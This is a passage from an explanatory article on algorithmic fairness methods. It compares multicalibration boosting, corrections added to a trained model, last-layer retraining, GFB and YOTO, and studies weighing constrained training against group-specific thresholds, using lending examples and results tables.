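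The tests on Meta's own models are more convincing on this point. In 27 live experiments, Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on models that were already boosted trees. MCGrad was significantly better in 24, and Meta adopted it for those models. On another platform, it improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models and, in a later period, 80.3% of 65 models. The median improvement in log loss was only about 1%, but the median overall calibration error fell by more than half. For the worst tenth of models in the later period, the calibration error rose by at least 26%.

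However, the reported production results measure overall performance and calibration, not calibration within groups. They show that the method is fast and usually improves predictions, but not how much fairer it made Meta's models.

### How long to keep correcting

In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove that with this kind of boosting, the multicalibration error on the training data approaches zero if each round finds nearly the best correction. After T rounds, the smallest error so far is at most on the order of 1/√T. Their bound on the error for new people shrinks only as the inverse sixth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They do not claim that this rate is the best possible.

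Their experiments on five data sets show why the lender should not just run more rounds. Training error kept falling over 20 rounds, but test error fell at first and then often rose, by up to about a third on the smaller data sets. With the standard version of the method, test error was lowest within the first two rounds on the three data sets with at most 2,000 records, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000.

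Globus-Harris and Livni Navon study which corrections the learner must be able to make. If it can only add a multiple of some function of the features to everyone's score, the result is multiaccurate. For multicalibration, it must also be able to limit the change to people whose current score is in a particular interval. The lender then has to round the scores into bands only once, at the end, and can choose the width of the bands after training. This approach needs at least as much data as older boosting methods, because a learner that can make such targeted changes overfits more easily.

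To test whether the correction is worthwhile on its own data, a lender can train one model on all its development records and another on part of them, using the rest for the correction. It can then compare both models, and a version with isotonic regression, on a separate test set, measuring overall accuracy as well as calibration in each group that is large enough.

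## Retraining only part of the model

Group-specific thresholds cannot recover a useful feature that the score has left out. Constrained training can, but the lender has to retrain the whole model, usually once for every tolerance it wants to try. As a compromise, some newer methods retrain only a small part of a trained model, or train the model once in a way that lets later adjustments take little computation.

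### A correction added to the old score

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the original model untouched and train a second, usually much simpler model T, whose output they add to the original score:

new score(x) = old score(x) + T(x)

For yes-or-no outcomes, they add the two on the log-odds scale, which keeps the new score between 0 and 1. T reads the applicant's features but does not need the group. Training minimises

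average distance between new and old scores + λ · fairness penalty

where the penalty can come from any constrained-training method that uses one. The lender needs the old scores and the applicants' features, but not the inside of the old model or its training procedure. Only the penalty requires records with a group label (and, for equalized odds, an outcome). For a new tolerance, the lender changes λ and retrains T alone.

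The first term compares the new scores with the old ones and ignores what actually happened, so it is not obvious that the result will be as accurate as constrained training. For linear regression it is. The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with every feature, so for any other linear model

average squared error = old model's average squared error + average squared distance from the old model

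In the earlier example with outcomes coded as −1 and 1, the best unconstrained score was 0.281X + 0.665A, with a squared error of 0.299. The fair score 0.6X has an average squared distance of 0.341 from that score. Its squared error is 0.640, the sum of 0.299 and 0.341. Because the old model's error is constant, minimizing the distance from the old model also minimizes the prediction error. With the same penalty added, both methods therefore have the same best model at every λ.

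Ţifrea and colleagues prove this for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, using a measure of distance that matches the loss. For the proof to hold, the old model must have the lowest possible loss on the training data, and the correction must be able to produce every model that constrained training could choose. The proof does not cover neural networks or decision trees.

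The old model is not always the best one available. An example is the sparse score from Woodworth and colleagues, which is 0.9 throughout group 1 and 0.1 throughout group 0. If the correction may use both inputs and has to meet equalized odds, the closest fair score is 0.69 for people with X = 1 and 0.31 for the rest, whereas constrained training would give 0.8 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 leads to the same decisions with both scores. But the correction uses X only because X tends to agree with A, which alone determines the old score. The distance term would give no weight to a feature that predicts repayment but is unrelated to the old score and the other features.

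The method also worked in tests that did not meet the conditions of the proof. In several tests, the old model was a three-layer neural network and the correction was only linear, but the trade-off curves still matched those of constrained training on data about census incomes, criminal defendants and school students. Tracing a curve on the census data took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4, or about 9 seconds per training run instead of 64. Compared with FairProjection, a post-processing method that transforms scores separately for each group, the correction could reduce the average gap in true and false positive rates by 32% to 53%, depending on the data, while increasing prediction error by at most 2%.

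The correction is open to the objection about proxies. On the census data, the correction was correlated with sex, and even among people of the same sex it varied with marital status and family relationship.

### When few records have a group label

Keeping the two models separate helps most when group labels are scarce. Ţifrea and colleagues trained on the census data with group labels for all records, for 1% and for 0.1% (fewer than 50 people). They compared the correction with constrained training, using the same equal-opportunity penalty for both.

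With all the labels, constrained training and the correction did about equally well. With 0.1% of them, constrained training quickly removed the gap among the few labelled people, while the gap on test data kept growing. Stopping the training early limits this overfitting but leaves the model worse at predicting income. With early stopping, constrained training barely improved on a trivial method that keeps the old decision with some probability and otherwise gives the favourable one. Even without early stopping, the correction reached similarly small gaps with much lower error, because the old model had already learned to predict from all the records.

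This was a single data set, and the test data recorded everyone's sex. A lender with only 50 labelled records could train such a correction but could not reliably check it.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network usually adds up weighted values from the layer before and turns the total into a score. Chai and colleagues freeze everything before it, including a step that reduces each person to two values. They then train four numbers: a weight for each of these values and a constant for each group. The objective is to maximise

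accuracy − λ · fairness gap

To get a useful gradient, the method fits a smooth distribution, such as a normal one, to the two values for each combination of group and outcome, and calculates the error rates from these distributions.

The lender needs access to the network's internals and records that include groups and outcomes. It also needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. To change the tolerance, the lender must refit the four numbers with a different λ.

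If the two weights keep their old values, changing the constants is the same as setting group-specific thresholds. The best retrained layer is therefore at least as good as the best thresholds, provided the estimated distributions are accurate. It can be better because new weights change the order of applicants within a group. For example, if the frozen layers still contain X but the old last layer didn't use it, retraining can put it to use. Retraining can't recover anything the frozen layers have discarded.

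Chai and colleagues also state a theorem that, at a gap of zero, their method is strictly more accurate than randomly flipping labels. The argument holds only if the two groups' ROC curves meet at a useful point, but in the introductory example they meet only at their ends. Thresholds without randomisation then reach a gap of zero only by approving everyone or no one, which gives 50% accuracy, while random flipping reaches 70%. New weights might make the curves meet at a useful point, but this isn't guaranteed. Chai and colleagues claim only that their method is better than or comparable to thresholds.

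The table gives accuracy and the equalized-odds gap on test data, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Original network | Group-specific thresholds | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 65.6%, gap 38.9 | 63.6%, gap 2.2 | 63.9%, gap 1.0 |
| Census income | 85.2%, gap 20.7 | 82.1%, gap 3.0 | 83.5%, gap 3.1 |
| Celebrity photographs | 82.7%, gap 26.4 | 80.8%, gap 5.5 | 81.5%, gap 3.0 |
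| Drug use | 70.6%, gap 22.6 | not tested | 68.8%, gap 5.0 |

(Gaps are in percentage points. The first three add up the differences in true and false positive rates. The drug data have three possible outcomes, and the gap there is the largest difference for any of them.)

Retraining was slightly more accurate than thresholds on all three data sets where both were tested, but the differences, 0.3 to 1.3 points, were no larger than the spread between runs. For demographic parity, a post-processing method that works from the scores did about as well as retraining on the defendant and photograph data sets. On the drug data, the new method was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than two other ways of retraining the last layer, and its gap was about a point smaller.

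### Training once for later threshold changes

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi keep ordinary group-specific thresholds but change how the model is trained beforehand. They want a model that gains as much accuracy as possible whenever the lender relaxes the tolerance.

Suppose the most accurate threshold for some group is 0.5, but demographic parity with a gap of zero requires 0.6. The lender then refuses everyone who scores between the two, and it can approve some of them if its tolerance for a gap is looser. Each such approval uses the same amount of tolerance, but approving someone with a score of s adds 2s − 1 expected correct decisions, which is 0.18 at a score of 0.59 and 0.02 at 0.51. Approving 50 more people therefore adds about nine expected correct decisions if their scores are near 0.59, and about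 one if they are near 0.51.

Sakata and Fukuchi prove that accuracy at any tolerance equals accuracy at zero tolerance plus the sum of these gains. They conclude that training should push the scores in between towards the fairest threshold. But accuracy at zero tolerance also depends on the scores. If 100 people score 0.59, a lender that refuses them all is correct for 41 of them, compared with 49 if they score 0.51. If the lender approves half, it is correct for about 50 in both cases. If it approves everyone, it is correct for about 59 at the higher score and 51 at the lower. In this example, pushing the scores towards the fairest threshold helps a lender with a loose tolerance and hurts one with a strict tolerance.

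Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) trains the earlier layers to minimise a mix of prediction loss and distance from the fairest threshold. It trains the final layers on prediction loss alone, so that the scores remain estimates of the true probability. The fairest threshold moves as the scores change, so GFB recalculates it for every batch of training data. For photographs, the method retrains a network already trained on general images. For tabular data, it keeps a large pre-trained model fixed and trains only the layers after it.

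After training, the lender freezes the network and uses held-out data to search for thresholds. The lender needs full access to training and must know the applicant's group when making a decision. GFB handles two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, but not equalized odds.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB under demographic parity with plain post-processing by FairBayes and with two constrained-training methods, EPO and FairBiNN. They also compared it with YOTO, a network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Each method produced ten combinations of accuracy and gap.

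They summarise each curve by its hypervolume. They rescale accuracy and the gap to run from 0 to 1 across all the methods, then choose a reference corner slightly worse than the worst values. Each point on a curve forms a rectangle with this corner, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. An accurate method with small gaps has a larger hypervolume. If the corner lies one ninth beyond the worst values, as it does when a curve has ten useful points, the maximum is 1.23.

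The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Data | FairBayes | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 0.607 ± 0.146 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| Photographs labelled by age (UTKFace) | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.846 ± 0.024 | 0.888 ± 0.024 | 0.748 ± 0.078 | 0.858 ± 0.025 |
| Census income (Adult) | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.649 ± 0.047 | 0.801 ± 0.038 |
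| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.819 ± 0.060 | 0.841 ± 0.074 | 0.644 ± 0.133 | 0.816 ± 0.038 |

Plain post-processing beat both constrained-training methods on Adult and trailed both on UTKFace and COMPAS. Most of these differences are within the spread between runs. The clearest exception is FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace.

Hypervolume scores a method on its best settings and ignores any setting that another of the method's settings beats on both criteria. A second measure penalises poor settings. On this second measure, plain post-processing did better than both constrained methods on all four data sets, and GFB did best.

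GFB had a higher average hypervolume than plain post-processing on every dataset, by a wide margin on CelebA but by only 0.016 on Adult. The comparison with EPO and YOTO somewhat favours both methods, because Sakata and Fukuchi selected the version of each with the largest hypervolume on validation data, but selected EPO and YOTO by their training objectives.

### A network that takes the trade-off as an input

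YOTO was first developed outside fairness research. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga train one network on many weightings of its losses and give it the weighting as an input. Google Research's *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* gives the example of image compression, where one network can replace the separate networks otherwise trained for each balance between image quality and compression.

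In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) apply the idea to the penalty weight λ. Each training step draws λ at random, and a small additional network uses it to scale and shift the main network's internal values. Training minimises prediction loss plus λ times the fairness penalty. It updates all parameters of both networks, so the lender needs the full training procedure and data. Afterwards the lender can change λ without retraining, and the network does not need the applicant's group as an input.

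Training the YOTO network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 models that an ordinary curve required. Taufiq and colleagues also used the network to estimate, with 95% confidence, a range for the smallest gap achievable at each accuracy. Because the range was computed from the network itself, YOTO's results were almost certain to fall within it, and all of them did. So did 98% of the results from separately trained models, 79% from the reductions approach and 65% from a post-processing method. The upper end of the range is valid even if the network is poor, so it is useful for an audit. A model whose gap is above it is very probably less fair than it could be at that accuracy.

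YOTO had the lowest hypervolume on all four data sets in Sakata and Fukuchi's tests. They note that in the original YOTO experiments, the network had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, so limited capacity is one possible reason. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a continuous family of networks together and selects among them with a single parameter. It reports results similar to, and sometimes better than, those of separately trained models.

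### Changing the tolerance after deployment

Suppose a lender that has accepted a demographic-parity gap of 0.10 must now reduce it to 0.05. Group 0 makes up 30% of applicants and has the higher approval rate. With post-processing, a single number t sets both thresholds, at 0.5 + t/0.6 for group 0 and 0.5 − t/1.4 for group 1. If t, estimated on held-out data, is 0.021 for the old tolerance and 0.042 for the new one, the threshold rises from 0.535 to 0.57 for group 0 and falls from 0.485 to 0.47 for group 1.

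The times below are for the census income data. The figure for FRAPPÉ comes from a different computer and includes a share of the time for training the old model.

| Approach | What the lender repeats | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds, after ordinary training or GFB | The search for t | 0.016 seconds |
| YOTO | Predictions for each λ it tries | About 0.5 seconds each |
| FRAPPÉ | Training of the correction for each λ | About 9 seconds each |
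| Retrained last layer | Fitting of four numbers for each λ | Not reported |
| Constrained training (EPO or FairBiNN) | Training of the whole model for each setting | 102 to 115 seconds each |

Sakata and Fukuchi list YOTO as needing no extra computation to adjust, but as with any penalty, the lender still has to find the λ that produces the required gap. Five attempts at constrained training take about ten minutes on the census data. On the celebrity photographs, where one run takes 37 to 76 minutes, five attempts take three to six hours, while the threshold search takes 0.05 seconds.

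Retraining with a new λ takes computing time and can change anyone's score, so the lender has to test accuracy and calibration again as well as the gap. Moving the thresholds affects only people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds, here 0.535 to 0.57 in group 0 and 0.47 to 0.485 in group 1.

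## Experiments that compare the approaches

In tests on 11,000 trained models, Cruz and Hardt found no support for the common view, repeated by Ferrara, that constrained training typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. That view is attractive in theory because constrained training balances the two during training. Cruz and Hardt also argue that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons with post-processing.

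### Unequal tolerances and unequal models

One error is to compare the accuracy of rules that have different fairness gaps. Constrained training usually leaves a small gap, while most post-processing software aims for zero. The lender in the introduction decided correctly for 80% of applicants with a single threshold, and for 77.5% after post-processing closed the gap in true positive rates. Suppose constrained training produces a model with 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.1. This model is half a point more accurate than the post-processed rule with no gap, but less accurate than post-processing with the same gap, since adjusting the lender's old score only until the gap is 0.1 gives 78.75% accuracy. The 2018 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues also compared rules with different gaps.

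The other error is to compare methods that use different base models. A researcher might adjust the outputs of a logistic regression and compare the result with boosted trees trained under a constraint. If the trees do better, it may be only because they predict repayment better.

### Unprocessing

To deal with unequal base models, Cruz and Hardt introduce a step called unprocessing. They keep the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, regardless of the fairness gap between groups. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness requirement.

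Suppose a second lender trains a model under an equal-opportunity constraint and applies it to the same 200 applicants. In group 0 it makes the same decisions as the first lender's model. In group 1 its scores are more informative:

| Score in group 1 | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 12 |
| Middle | 7 | 11 |
| Low | 5 | 27 |

As trained, the model approves people in group 1 with high or middle scores. Its true positive rate is 0.9 in both groups, and its accuracy is 81%. The first lender's adjusted score was 77.5% accurate at the same gap, so constrained training appears to be 3.5 points more accurate.

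Unprocessing raises the threshold in group 1 to exclude the middle scores, where defaulters outnumber repayers. Accuracy rises to 83% and the gap rises to 0.14. The first lender's score was 80% accurate without a fairness requirement, so three of the 3.5 points come from better scores. If the second lender had trained its model without a constraint and obtained the same scores, group-specific thresholds would have given it the same fair rule, with 81% accuracy.

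Unprocessing barely changes a model that was trained without fairness constraints. If a score is calibrated in every group, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is the same for all groups. It equals the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative, which is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad.

### The study of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey, with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and other). They tested four ordinary kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and five fairness methods. Three of the methods use constrained training. Exponentiated gradient and grid search are the two versions of the reductions approach, and FairGBM builds constraints into boosted trees. The other two are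 pre-processing methods. One removes the correlation between the features and the group, and the other replaces the features with a representation meant to hide the group.

Not every fairness method works with every kind of model, but together they gave 20 combinations. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 random settings, which makes 1,000 models per task. They then proceeded as follows:

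1. Train all the models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20%, and select the single most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same 20%, compute the best group-specific thresholds for that model's scores at each tolerance for the equalized-odds gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting rules with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

On every task and at every tolerance, the thresholds matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. The pre-processing methods did poorly, and methods that hid the group in a new representation could achieve small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

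"Matched" results can differ slightly, but on the census data the differences would have to be very small. On the largest tasks, with 320,000 test records and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points for accuracy and wider for the gap.

Cruz and Hardt repeated the five experiments with only White and Black people, which gives constrained training fewer conditions to satisfy. Thresholds again matched or beat every other method. But two of these tests are nearly uninformative, because the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01 on the employment and change-of-address tasks. On the income task its gap was 0.16, compared with 0.38 with four groups.

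The eleventh experiment used a medical survey of 49,075 people to predict who would use health services at least ten times a year. The result was the same. However, with 15,675 test records, the margin of error for accuracy is roughly 0.6 percentage points, so this experiment could have missed a modest advantage for constrained training.

Solving for the thresholds also took much less time, usually a few seconds once the scores were available. On the income and health insurance tasks, exponentiated gradient took about 10 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. On the other data sets, both versions of the reductions approach took 10 to 100 times as long. FairGBM added relatively little time.

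### Where the most accurate scores came from

Cruz and Hardt summarise their advice as "Take the best available unconstrained model and optimize over group-specific thresholds". But on three of the five census tasks, they selected a model that a fairness method had produced and whose thresholds they had reset.

| Census task | Records | How the selected boosted trees were trained |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary training |
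| Health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary training |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | After removing correlations with race |
| Employment | 2.3 million | After removing correlations with race |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Grid search under a constraint |

On these three tasks, the experiment shows that thresholds are enough once someone has found the best score, but not that ordinary training would have found one just as good. Cruz and Hardt note that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary boosted trees, and suggest that the extra computation may be one reason.

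The fairness methods may also have won partly because they had more attempts. Boosted trees appeared in six of the 20 combinations, and only one of those six used ordinary training. If all six produced equally good scores, ordinary training would supply the winner about one time in six, and here it did so on two tasks out of five. On the income task, Cruz and Hardt found that the unprocessed constrained models overlapped with the ordinary ones in both accuracy and gap. A lender can allow for this by including a few constrained models among its candidates and judging all the candidates by their unprocessed accuracy.

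### Limits of the result

In theory, thresholds are hard to beat when a score is close to Bayes-optimal. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees come this close on tabular data (records with a fixed set of columns). This is plausible with a million records, but they infer it from the results without measuring it. They add that scores trained on smaller data sets, such as the medical survey, may be further from Bayes-optimal.

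Selecting a model by its unprocessed accuracy can fail when the candidates are poor. In the example by Woodworth and colleagues, one model copies the group A and another copies the feature X. Unprocessing the second model makes its decisions identical to the first model's. Both then have an accuracy of 90%, so they tie. But at an equalized-odds gap of zero, the model that copies X reaches 80% accuracy and the model that copies A only 50%. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that such cases exist, but report that none arose among their 11,000 models.

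The thresholds also depend on each person's race, so an American employer or lender could use the thresholds' accuracy only as a benchmark for a rule that doesn't use race.

The study covers only one fairness criterion, equalized odds, and only methods with ready-to-use software. It leaves out images and text, as well as two popular data sets: the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, because of errors in how the data were gathered, and a German credit file, which has only 1,000 records from the 1970s.

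### When the rule cannot use the group

Xian and Zhao instead compared the approaches using decision rules that do not use the group. They tested three post-processing methods: LinearPost, which replaces the group with an estimate of it; FairProjection, which transforms the scores; and a third method that searches for a correction on labelled data. The constrained methods were exponentiated gradient and adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to detect the group from the first network's internal values while the first is trained to prevent this.

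The experiments used census incomes (the older Adult set and the newer survey), COMPAS, and 393,423 short biographies from which a model predicts one of 28 occupations. The model for the biographies was a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model. The experiments tested demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and the results were averaged over five runs.

Constrained training was sometimes more accurate, but in most cases it could not reduce gaps as far as post-processing could, particularly when there were more than two possible outcomes. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of the training problem. Exponentiated gradient needs many rounds, and they stopped it after 50, when it was already the slowest method compared. Adversarial training is unstable because its two networks are trained on conflicting objectives. LinearPost avoids both problems because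 it only has to solve a linear program.

Constrained training's accuracy advantage may come partly from how the data were divided. Post-processing needs its own set of records, which constrained training could use to train the model. On Adult and COMPAS, the constrained models therefore learned from 70% of the records, while the models for post-processing learned from only 35%. For COMPAS, that is about 3,700 people compared with 1,850. On the newer income data, the shares were 70% and 63%, so the division matters much less there.

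The finding about many outcomes is based on one constrained method, adversarial training, which works only with neural networks. The version of exponentiated gradient in this benchmark handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it could not be used for the 28 occupations or for a task with five income brackets. Other constrained methods may not share adversarial training's failure to reach small gaps.

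Post-processing also has difficulty when there are many outcomes. Equalized odds for two sexes and 28 occupations requires 3,136 constraints, and LinearPost took about 47 minutes to solve for its corrections, compared with about 40 seconds for demographic parity. FairProjection ran out of memory when correcting for equalized odds on the tasks with more than two outcomes. LinearPost's actual fairness gaps could also exceed the tolerance when it was set very small.

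Xian and Zhao ran some attribute-aware experiments, but only with LinearPost. Including the group as an input made the models more accurate but, before correction, less fair. After correction, the fairness gaps were usually smaller than those of the attribute-blind classifiers, because LinearPost no longer had to estimate the group. Xian and Zhao did not run constrained training with the same information, so these results cannot confirm or contradict Cruz and Hardt's findings.

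### Thresholds against a multi-gradient method

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) compared group-specific thresholds with PF-SMG, a constrained-training method, on the Adult data. PF-SMG uses the gradients of the prediction loss and of an approximation of the demographic-parity gap. Both approaches used logistic regression and the same 5,000 training records. The thresholds gave clearly better trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity.

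This comparison favours the thresholds in two ways. The thresholds depend on the group, while PF-SMG's rules do not. Wilms and Heitz also used the test data, instead of separate records, to choose the best of 10,000 pairs of thresholds, though this advantage is probably small because the test set has 40,222 people.

They argue that knowing the group does not explain the whole difference. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 for both groups, so knowing the group does not help, yet PF-SMG was still less accurate. The argument is sound, but it also means that the base models were unequal. Part of the advantage of thresholding at smaller gaps probably comes from the better underlying logistic regression, and unprocessing the PF-SMG models would have shown how much.

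Wilms and Heitz also sorted people into bins by their estimated probability of a high income and calculated the share of each bin that PF-SMG gave a positive decision. At a gap of 0.05, the share rose at a lower probability in one group than in the other, so the method had roughly reproduced group-specific thresholds without being given the group. They describe the gradual rise as a smoothed-out threshold. But the probabilities came from a separate model, and any classifier that ranks people somewhat differently from that model would produce a gradual rise, even if it applied a sharp threshold to its own scores.

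### Constrained training and post-processing with several outcomes

Zhang and colleagues developed a constrained-training method and a post-processing method from the same formula for the best attribute-blind rule. They mostly compared each method with others of the same type. To test whether randomised rules differ from deterministic ones, they also ran both methods on the same four data sets, with a very strict demographic parity tolerance of 0.1 percentage points. The table gives accuracy and the remaining gap, in percentage points, for the randomised versions.

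| Data | Possible outcomes | Constrained training | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 82.8%, gap 0.5 | 83.2%, gap 0.5 |
| Brazilian exam scores | 5 | 29.6%, gap 1.9 | 27.5%, gap 0.6 |
| Census income | 5 | 47.0%, gap 2.6 | 44.3%, gap 5.5 |
| Celebrity photographs | 4 | 71.5%, gap 1.6 | 73.8%, gap 1.7 |

Neither method met the tolerance on any data set. Constrained training did better on both measures for census income, while post-processing was more accurate on the photographs with almost the same gap. On the exam scores, constrained training was more accurate but left a gap three times as large, so the two results are not directly comparable. Each result is an average of three runs with no reported spread, so small differences may be due to chance.

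The large gap after post-processing on census income may arise because the blind correction has to estimate which of five racial groups each person belongs to, using uncalibrated models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not calibrate the models behind any of the post-processing methods, although calibration had often helped LinearPost.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods. They trained under the constraint until the gap fell below a chosen level, such as 0.05, and then applied the post-processing step. On the exam and census data, the results were usually between those of the two methods used alone, with slight improvements in some cases. The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues is similar, but its second step uses group membership.

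### Why the results differ

The studies differed in several ways at once. The table also includes the trade-off curve comparison from *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* by Sakata and Fukuchi.

| Study | Data | Group known when deciding | Criterion | Base models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | Tabular | Yes, for thresholds | Equalized odds | Boosted trees and three other kinds | Thresholds matched or beat all other methods |
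| Xian and Zhao | Tabular, text | No | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks, BERT | Constrained training sometimes more accurate; post-processing usually reached smaller gaps |
| Wilms and Heitz | Tabular | Only for thresholds | Demographic parity | Logistic regression | Thresholds better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tabular, images | No | Demographic parity | Logistic regression, neural networks | Each approach ahead on some data |
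| Sakata and Fukuchi | Tabular, images | Yes, for thresholds | Demographic parity | Neural networks | Each approach ahead on some data |

Much of the disagreement between the 2018 study by Agarwal and colleagues and the one by Cruz and Hardt comes from how much unfairness each allowed the thresholds. Both studies tested exponentiated gradient and grid search on tabular data. In the 2018 study, these methods sometimes outperformed the thresholds. That advantage disappeared when Cruz and Hardt allowed the thresholds the same tolerance for unfairness as these methods and calculated them from records outside the training data.

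Whether post-processing has access to group membership explains most of the apparent conflict between the results of Cruz and Hardt and those of Xian and Zhao. Post-processing needs only one good score when the group is known, but also needs a good estimate of the group when it is unknown. The two studies agree on how well each approach controls the gap. Cruz and Hardt found that the gap varied widely among constrained models, while thresholds could be set to meet a chosen tolerance.

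The base model matters for the census income data, on which Cruz and Hardt reached a different conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt predicted one of two outcomes with boosted trees and used people's race in the decisions. Zhang and colleagues predicted one of five income brackets with a small neural network and did not use race. Post-processing is at a disadvantage when the score is less accurate or a person's group has to be estimated, so the two results are compatible.

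*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses techniques from constrained training to train a separate correction for an existing model, and reports that this matches the performance of the original constrained methods almost exactly. As with FRAPPÉ, the result suggests that post-processing loses some accuracy because it uses only the old score and the group, whereas a trained correction can also use the features.

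The image results are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues found that post-processing did better than constrained training on celebrity photographs, while Sakata and Fukuchi found that one of the constrained methods had a clear lead on photographs labelled by age. The studies differ in the number of outcomes, the networks and access to group membership. Zhang and colleagues did not unprocess their constrained models, so a difference in the underlying scores could explain part of their result. Overfitting by large networks may also have hurt constrained training in some experiments but not others.
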